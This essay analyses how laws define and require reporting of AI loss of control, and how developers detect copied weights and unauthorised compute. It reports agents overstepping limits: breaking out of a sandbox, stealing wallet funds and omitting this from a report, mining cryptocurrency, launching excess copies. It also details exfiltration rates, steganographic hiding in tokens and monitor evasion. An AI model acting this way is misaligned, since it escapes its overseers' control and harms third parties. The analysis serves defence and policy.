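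This definition fits the July breakout well, and it usefully covers conduct that could cause harm as well as conduct that has. But it is too narrow to define loss of control. An agent that copied its weights to a server it had rented with stolen money might never touch a third party's confidential information. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security, but a requirement to have such protections would not oblige developers to report their failure. Extending SB 53 to models in evaluation would not have been enough to make the July breakout reportable. The law already covers incidents during internal use, and the main obstacles were the injury requirement and the conditions on deception.

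A broader change may come from AB 1, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend incident reporting to events like the previous summer's "loss-of-control incidents". Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's threshold, which is more cautious than the state's answer about the July breakout.

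Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the new bills, adds that AB 1 would lower the size threshold for covered models to 10²⁵ operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz also covers SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced the same day. It would limit the share of computing power that companies may spend on AI research and development, and delay the use of new models for that work. "Human control" in its title mainly refers to how fast AI advances, so a developer could comply with every limit in the bill and still lose track of an agent.

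Neither bill is law. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027.

### Loss of control in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, keeps the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Unauthorised access to weights and "loss of control of such model" are reportable whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred. If the developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

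Without the injury requirement, the missing definition matters a great deal. The clause on weights covers the agent that copied its own weights. Cases are harder when an agent leaves its sandbox but the weights stay on the developer's machines, as happened in July. That breakout was not a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. It was a loss of control under the definition that Uuk and colleagues use, because OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents. A developer that chose the wrong definition would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation.

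The bill's other provisions do not settle what "loss of control" means. Its definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's phrase about a model evading the control of its developer or user, but lawyers could argue that Congress would have used that phrase again if it had meant the same thing by "loss of control." The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department write rules on several subjects, including the form of reports and the size thresholds for developers, but not on the meaning of "loss of control."

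The bill requires much stronger grounds for government action than for reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is again 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An agent loose on the internet might therefore have to be reported within three days without the government gaining any power to switch it off. This is sensible because an unnecessary report does far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

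The July text would also have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting duties, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. One rival, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The other, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. That liability would not depend on anyone's definition of control. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills.

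An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shows how hard it is to define loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" with a list of behaviours. The list includes subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms, which most people would accept. It also includes behaving contrary to instructions, which chatbots do every day, so requiring a report each time would produce far too many reports.

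### Europe's separate definitions

The EU uses one definition for assessing the risk of losing control and another for reporting incidents. Its voluntary code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. An event that meets this definition does not have to be reported for that reason alone. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", which lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

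The code goes further than the AI Act on weight exfiltration. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model exfiltrates its own weights. So if a signatory's agent copied itself to an outside server, the signatory would probably have to report the breach, even if the copy did no damage.

It is less clear whether European law covers the 2026 breakouts. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the exclusion puts this kind of testing outside the law. One could argue that an attack on a real company counts as testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI had planned for its agents to stay in a sandbox. The European Commission may soon have to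 take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and in December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The table compares the triggers that come closest to loss of control.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Harm required | Deadline | Internal use covered? |
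| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, June 2024 version (vetoed) | Escape or theft of weights; unrequested autonomous behaviour; failure of controls | None, but a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Not excluded |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Loss of control; unauthorised access to weights | Death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Yes |
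| California SB 53 (in force) | Deception of the developer | None, but materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Yes, except in tests designed to elicit it |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Loss of control, undefined; unauthorised access to weights | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Yes |
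| California AB 1 (introduced) | Wider than SB 53, to include the summer 2026 incidents | Less than SB 53 requires | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk | Yes |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model exfiltrating its own weights | None beyond the breach | Five days | Disputed for testing before release |

Shorter deadlines help only once the developer knows about an incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Even AB 1's one-hour deadline would not have started during those days. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training and testing could shorten that delay, and so could AB 1's evaluators inside large companies, if they have access to the logs.

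## Copied weights: what counts and how it is detected

In the earlier example of an agent that copied its own weights, an engineer found the copy after a week and deleted it. If nobody had found it, the developer would have lost all five powers of control over that copy at once. Deleting every file the developer owned would not have affected it, because a copied model needs no connection to the developer, and whoever holds it can make more. The police might have seized the server, but then the state, rather than the developer, would have stopped the copy.

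### Which copies count

Besides theft by intruders and employees, weights can leak through licensees. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its older models.

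A model running as an agent with access to its own weights could also copy itself. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures some of the skills this would take. All these cases should count, because in each one the developer is unable to stop the copy.

Partial copies are harder to classify. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. That is usually right. Researchers have recovered a model's exact final layer just by sending requests to its API, but nobody can run a model with only that layer. However, if the thief compressed the weights before sending them, a copy can contain a small fraction of the original data and still work well. A better test than the fraction of data copied is therefore whether the copy runs, or whether someone could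 make it run for far less than the cost of training a new model.

Imitating a model should not count as copying its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many requests and trains another model on the answers. According to Brown and colleagues, models that outsiders make this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. Even a very good imitation would be a new model with its own weights. It could be just as dangerous as a copy, but so could a competitor's independently trained model. The original developer may have lost a commercial advantage, but it can still stop every copy of the system it built.

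Unauthorised use should not count by itself either. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had got access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. If intruders like these use a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can shut them out, which it could not do if they had the weights.

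### How long a model takes to leave

Weights are large, which helps the defender because they take longer to copy out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. The transfer time is the file size divided by the rate at which data can get out. At 10 megabytes a second, that is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it is about 116 days.

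A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Developers also compress models, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can accept decompression that is slow and takes a lot of compute, and Brown and colleagues exploited this difference. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then did the same to the remaining error, up to four times. After decompressing the model, they retrained it briefly to recover the performance lost to compression.

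This reduced storage to 1.15 bits per parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Compared with storage at eight bits per parameter, the saving is about sevenfold.

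| Model | Size | Time at 10 MB a second | Time at 100 KB a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 28 hours | 116 days |
| One trillion parameters, 1.15 bits each | 144 GB | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 30 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 30 GB | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 30 billion parameters, 1.15 bits each | 4.3 GB | 7 minutes | 12 hours |

The compressed rows are based on the assumption that larger models compress as well as the small one did, and the evidence for this is mixed. The score of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same exam fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though the model had only a twentieth as much retraining. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits, a 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of that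 model, so it is unclear how well it would work.

An outbound limit gives the developer time to notice a theft. At 100 kilobytes a second, a security team that reviews traffic monthly would have three chances to catch the thief before the full terabyte had left, but possibly none if the model had been compressed. The limit also has to cover the whole data centre. If it applied to each server separately, a thief who controlled 10,000 servers could send a different piece of the model from each one and finish in about 17 minutes.

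Such a limit works however the attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. But the limit must still let customers' answers through. The paper suggests compressing text before it leaves, because text compresses much better than weights, so the developer can set a tighter limit without cutting off customers. It also proposes letting the most capable models communicate only by answering very short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full replies. These measures would not stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a portable drive.

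### Logs and traffic counts

The simplest evidence of copying is a record of who opened the files containing the weights. An unfamiliar account reading a whole model at 3 a.m. is good reason to investigate. But servers that run the model load all its weights whenever they start, so a thief who controls one may leave no unusual entry in the log. A thief might also use an authorised employee's account or delete the log. These records have no general error rate, since their reliability depends on how many people and programs can legitimately read the files.

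Traffic counts can catch some thefts that access logs miss. The developer adds up the data leaving its servers and compares the total with what customers requested. Brown and colleagues note that servers running language models do one predictable job, which makes strange traffic easier to spot, but that their workload varies so much that normal fluctuations could hide an attack.

A careful thief would not add any traffic. Someone who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers and collect them through customer accounts, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate how many days this would take:

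days = (model size × compressed fraction) ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × hidden fraction)

They consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and hidden data that makes up a tenth of each answer. Their figures imply that the theft would take 6,000 days if each account received ten pages of text a day, or 188 days if the model were also compressed 32-fold. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

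They assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the text-only theft about a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83% chance with it. These percentages only illustrate how much speed matters, because the daily chance is a guess and doesn't change with how active the thief is. A copy compressed 32-fold would also be worse than the original. At a similar level of compression, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 48.4% on MMLU.

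The same paper tested a way to disrupt slow thefts. The developer periodically transforms the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen in different weeks do not fit together. The defence proved weak because a thief can use standard linear algebra to put the pieces into a consistent form. The team got one layer treated this way working inside another model with only tens of training steps, although recovering a whole model was much harder.

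### Checking answers by replaying them

To catch weights hidden in ordinary answers, a developer can check whether the model should have produced those answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the server picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A number called a seed determines the random choices, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same token.

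A thief who controls the server can send data by interfering with the choice of tokens. When two tokens are about equally plausible, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the answer would still read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging every prompt, answer and seed, then replaying a random sample on a separate, trusted server. That server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes less server time than generating it again.

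Even when no one has tampered with a server, its output does not always match the replay. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the team's experiments, about 2% of tokens were at points where this could happen, and a thief can hide data in the choice of token at those points.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much a thief could send without triggering the check. If the check would accept any of four tokens at one point in an answer, the thief can send at most two bits there. They added this up over whole answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and found that the check cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. This makes a theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service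 that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, while its list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token separately and errors are independent, even the lower figure would produce a false flag in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and the higher figure would do so in more than 99%. A security team could not investigate every flag, so it would need a way to combine them, and the paper leaves that method to each developer.

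Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested what happens without a good way of combining flags by raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. On three of four models, this rule raised an alarm on every honest run of 250 answers, and on the fourth it did so on 98.4% of honest runs. It also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, because this thief used only tokens that the model ranked high, and the rule counts a token as dangerous only if the model ranked it low.

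Their own method keeps a running score. It looks for answers containing a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, because the two leading tokens were not close. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the method multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer affects the score. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If one honest answer in ten contains a mismatch, these factors average exactly 1, so honest traffic does not tend to raise the score. Six mismatches in a row would multiply the score by about 480.

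The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, and honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that score, however long the monitoring continues. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for how far apart the two leading tokens must be. The total chance of a false alarm, allowing for errors in estimating q, is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to estimate q.

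Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detected every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically within six to 14 answers, with no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where mismatches are common even without an attack. The method detected every such attack that sent 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token. Large mismatches were already more common in the second model's answers without an attack.

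At 0.03 bits per token, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than 260 trillion tokens. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would need about nine months, even if the thief controlled all of its output. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key, and a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens to send.

Replay also assumes that the logs and the checking server are secure, that the thief cannot predict which answers the developer will check, and that no data can leave by another route. Rinberg and colleagues note that replay does not help if a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, since the trusted server would produce the same answer. This could be a serious gap for agents, because if an agent read its own weights from a file and copied them into its output, the replay might match perfectly.

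### Recognising a stolen model

If these methods fail, the developer may still recognise its model after someone else starts using it. The easiest way is to compare weights, which requires access to the suspect model's files. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, compute a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights that survive some ways of disguising them. They report high accuracy even after someone has compressed a model, removed parts of it or trained it further. They also warn that earlier fingerprints had high false-positive rates and that people could use some to make false ownership claims.

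A developer can also add a mark in advance. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model to record when and where the developer had stored that copy. They could still read it without errors after further training. A developer could use a mark like this to trace a leak to a data centre or licensee. Brown and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark.

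A thief is more likely to offer the stolen model as an online service than to hand over its files. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) calls tests that need only access to such a service "black-box" fingerprinting. The tester sends chosen prompts and looks for answers that only the original model or its descendants would give. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tried this with five base models and about 700 suspect models, and found high detection rates with almost no false positives. According to the paper, detection may get worse if the service limits the number of requests or hides details of the output.

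The thief may also try to keep the model from being recognised. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) criticises earlier work for testing fingerprints mainly against ordinary changes, such as a little extra training. A hostile host could filter out any test prompt that looked unusual. If the thief used the model only in private, nobody else could test it.

Even a strong match shows only where a model came from, not whether the copy was authorized. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presents evidence that Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, was derived from Qwen-2.5 14B, which Huawei denied. Qwen-2.5 14B is an open-weight model, so a match would not show that anyone had stolen weights. To show that a copy is unauthorized, a developer also needs records of who was allowed to have one.

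### What "no sign" of access proves

In two security cases in October 2026, companies told the public that they had no evidence of access to their weights. In the first, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room, and the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, who has since pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights".

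How much this proves depends on how likely OpenAI's records were to show any copying. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 5% chance that an employee copied the weights. If such copying had a 90% chance of appearing in the logs, finding nothing reduces the probability to about 0.5%. If the chance was only 20%, the probability falls only to about 4%. OpenAI did not say what it had checked, and it mentioned only improper access. Someone whose job involves handling weights could copy them using access that looked proper. The FBI was still investigating at the time, so we can conclude only that OpenAI had not found anything yet.

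In the second case, Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that AI agents from Cathedral, a security startup, got into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) that drew on the Washington Post, Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before the agents got in through another company's business software. They reached pay details and Slack conversations about advanced models, but Anthropic said they did not reach model weights or its AI systems' code. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

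This is better evidence than OpenAI's statement, because Anthropic named the systems the agents had reached, which were business systems. But Anthropic's monitoring flagged only part of the activity, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done. If that accusation is right, Cathedral's account is not enough to establish what the agents reached, and the evidence that the weights are safe comes mainly from Anthropic's own logs. Neither company published traffic figures, which could have shown whether enough data had left to contain a model.

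### A criterion for copied weights

Under this criterion, a developer has lost control of a copy if anyone has a runnable copy of the weights outside authorised custody, or if the model has put one there. "Runnable" includes a compressed or damaged copy that someone could easily repair, but not an encrypted copy without the key. The holder does not need the necessary chips yet, because they could rent them later. "Authorised custody" includes customers who hold the weights under a contract, so the Pentagon's copies of Claude do not meet this criterion, but a copy that a contractor took home without permission would.

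The best proof is the copy itself, if its weights match the original's and there is no record of permission to keep it where it was found. A black-box fingerprint is weaker evidence, but it may be enough if the developer never released or licensed the model. If someone claims to have stolen the weights, the developer can test the claim by asking for the values at randomly chosen positions in the model. Traffic records can also support a finding if they show about as much data as the model contains going to an unknown address.

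Rebutting a suspicion is harder, because finding that a suspect model's weights do not match clears that model but does not show that no other copy exists. The developer needs to show that a runnable copy could not have left, which might be possible for an internal research model with no customers. If the model has a trillion parameters and its data centre has sent out only five gigabytes since training began, the weights almost certainly have not left over the network, and the developer only has to account for portable drives and backups. A public service may send out five gigabytes in less than ten minutes, so its developer would need secure access logs and regular replay checks from before the suspected theft. Without them, it should report that it does not know whether a copy exists.

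## Computing power the system obtained for itself

Copied model weights need chips to run on, and an AI system might obtain those chips for itself. An agent can also take computing power without copying weights, by starting extra jobs in the data centre where it already works.

An AI system obtains compute for itself by first gaining access to an account, money or a machine that nobody gave it permission to use, and then using it to start work. The condition is fully met once the work is running and no authorised person knows about it. An employee who secretly told the system to start the job does not count as an authorised person. If an engineer notices the job and lets it run to study it, the developer still has control because the engineer can end it.

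### Whose machines and whose model

How much control the developer loses depends on where the work runs and which model the agent runs on.

| Where the work runs | Which model the agent uses | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own data centre | The developer's model | Stop everything, once it finds the job |
| A rented or hacked server outside | The developer's model, over the internet | Cut off the model, though other programs on the server may keep running |
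| A rented or hacked server outside | A copy of the developer's weights | Nothing without help from the server's owner |
| A rented or hacked server outside | An open-weight model that the agent downloaded | Nothing without help from the server's owner |

The case in the last row is easy to overlook. An agent running on a closed model could install an open-weight model on an outside server and give it the same instructions and tools. Methods for detecting copied weights would miss this, because the agent would not have copied the developer's weights.

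Work inside the data centre is the easiest to stop, but it can still be dangerous. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives the example of agents that write malware to infiltrate the developer's infrastructure and then expand harmful work on the developer's servers.

### METR's study of four AI companies

The best evidence about unauthorised jobs inside AI companies comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about what the models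 could do and how staff used and monitored them.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript about the study, gives an example involving compute. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use another model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent with a limited budget could therefore take extra compute just to finish its task, without any long-term plan. METR knew of no case outside artificial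 scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

To study what opportunities a hostile model would have, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as one, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. According to 80,000 Hours, the researcher found a gap that would let about one copy of a frontier model run unmonitored, but expected Anthropic to catch a misbehaving model within days or at most weeks. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This is relevant to real models because monitors can often read their chain of thought, which is the equivalent of those notes.

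The agents' means of evading detection were weaker. The researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. A hidden deployment would also have to go unnoticed in cloud logs and billing records, and one inconsistency could expose it.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours omits "plausibly" in its introduction, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is. METR did not claim that any agent had started a rogue deployment.

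METR admits that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact private information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These arrangements are more likely to have made the public report too mild than too alarming.

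The study also describes models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026 but had apparently not published one by early December. Its reviews that autumn addressed other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) was part of a study of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

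Another round should be easier, at least at Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published a month earlier, recommends that evaluators with such access assess companies continuously, cover agents' permissions and monitoring, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

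### Agents that took resources

The clearest documented case of an agent misusing compute involves ROME, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where a team was training ROME, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the engineers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration error or an outside attack.

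The violations recurred with no clear pattern, so the engineers compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the engineers saw in the model's logs that it had started the actions responsible. The agent had not been asked to take these actions and did not need them for its tasks. In one episode, it opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. The team also found that some of its chips had been mining cryptocurrency instead of training the model.

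ROME fits the condition only in part. The team had already assigned the chips to training, so the agent diverted compute rather than acquiring more. The mining was also not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because mining software is not an agent. But the engineers had not authorised the mining and did not know about it until the firewall alerted them. The team's account does not include the number of chips or the hours lost, so the scale of the incident is hard to judge.

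Mining traffic alone would be weak evidence against an agent. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from China's cybersecurity watchdog that malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running mining software. The evidence about ROME is stronger because the engineers matched the traffic to actions in the agent's logs. Chinese rules published later, in September 2026, require abnormal behaviour to be blocked, including agents gaining access on their own initiative, according to InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation.

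An AI system can also get computing power by obtaining money to pay for it. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed to run an app on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which charges fees in test tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had neither tokens nor permission to spend any. The model wrote a script to check 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were public, paid the fees from one of them, and didn't mention this in its final report.

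The tokens were almost worthless and were not used to buy any servers. But OpenAI discovered the incident only during an audit on September 25, so the detection lag, the time from the start of an event to its discovery, was 91 days. An agent that had rented a server with stolen money could have used it for three months if an audit like this had been the only check.

### Reconciling hours with jobs

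In its own data centres, a developer can look for unauthorised work much as an accountant looks for missing money. It can measure how long each accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, is in use, and subtract the time it can trace to approved jobs:

unexplained hours = metered accelerator hours − hours traced to authorised jobs

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators in constant use, for a total of 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. If the accounts can be wrong by 0.5%, or 12,000 accelerator-hours a day, an agent could run 500 accelerators around the clock without anyone noticing.

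Averaging over many days helps if the errors are random. Suppose the daily error is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 500 accelerators. An excess of 500 on one day means little, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about one day in six. But the standard deviation of a 25-day average is only 0.1%, or 100 accelerators, so a steady excess of 500 would stand out. Averaging does not help if the error is always in the same direction, for instance because the accounts never include failed jobs. Averaging would also miss an agent that took 500 accelerators for a single afternoon.

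Totals would miss the small deployments that METR considered plausible. If one copy of a frontier model needed 50 accelerators, it would use 0.05% of this data centre, a tenth of the accounting error. A better method is to list every job running on every machine and match each one to an approval. Any unmatched job, however small, is a reason to investigate. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who starts them, so an employee may not know about a job running in their name. The developer should therefore ask employees to confirm the jobs in their names.

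Even this would have missed the mining in the ROME case, because the training job was approved and the hours spent mining would have counted as training. To catch such a diversion, a developer has to check whether a job does the work it is meant to do, for instance by comparing the training it completes with the amount expected from its chips in that time. Network traffic is a useful second check, and it alerted the ROME team.

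### Tests of self-replication

The developer's meters do not cover outside machines, so it matters whether agents could gain access to them. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing the model on new compute, and staying there for long periods. In 2025 it tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts more than 50% of the time in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could start servers at cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting deployments.

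AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers in its tasks where possible. It considers failure on these tasks good evidence that a model cannot replicate itself, but does not claim that a model that succeeds on all of them can. Completing a chain of steps is harder than completing any one of them. A model with a 50% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 6% of the time.

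RepliBench gives models explicit tasks, whereas *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether agents would replicate without instructions to do so. The study put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster of servers, with ten trials per model in each of two settings. In the first, demand rose and the agent had to restore normal performance. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both launched extra copies of the service in every trial, but the Qwen model always launched more than it needed and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In the second, the agents' instructions warned that the system might shut down copies to save resources, and Claude Sonnet 4 launched too many in 90% of trials.

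The experiment mostly measured excessive use of resources that the agents could legitimately use, since they had permission to manage the cluster and instructions to keep the service healthy. The team's conclusion that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. The proprietary models, such as Claude, ran on outside servers throughout, so their weights did not move. Some of the comparisons also depend on very few trials. o4-mini replicated in 20% of trials when the team forbade it to use cluster resources and in 30% when the team also threatened it with shutdown, a difference of one trial in ten. The laboratory's broader risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), nevertheless includes termination threats.

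*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research that went much further towards complete replication. The researchers told models to break into a server and install a working language model there, together with the software needed to run it as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
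| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

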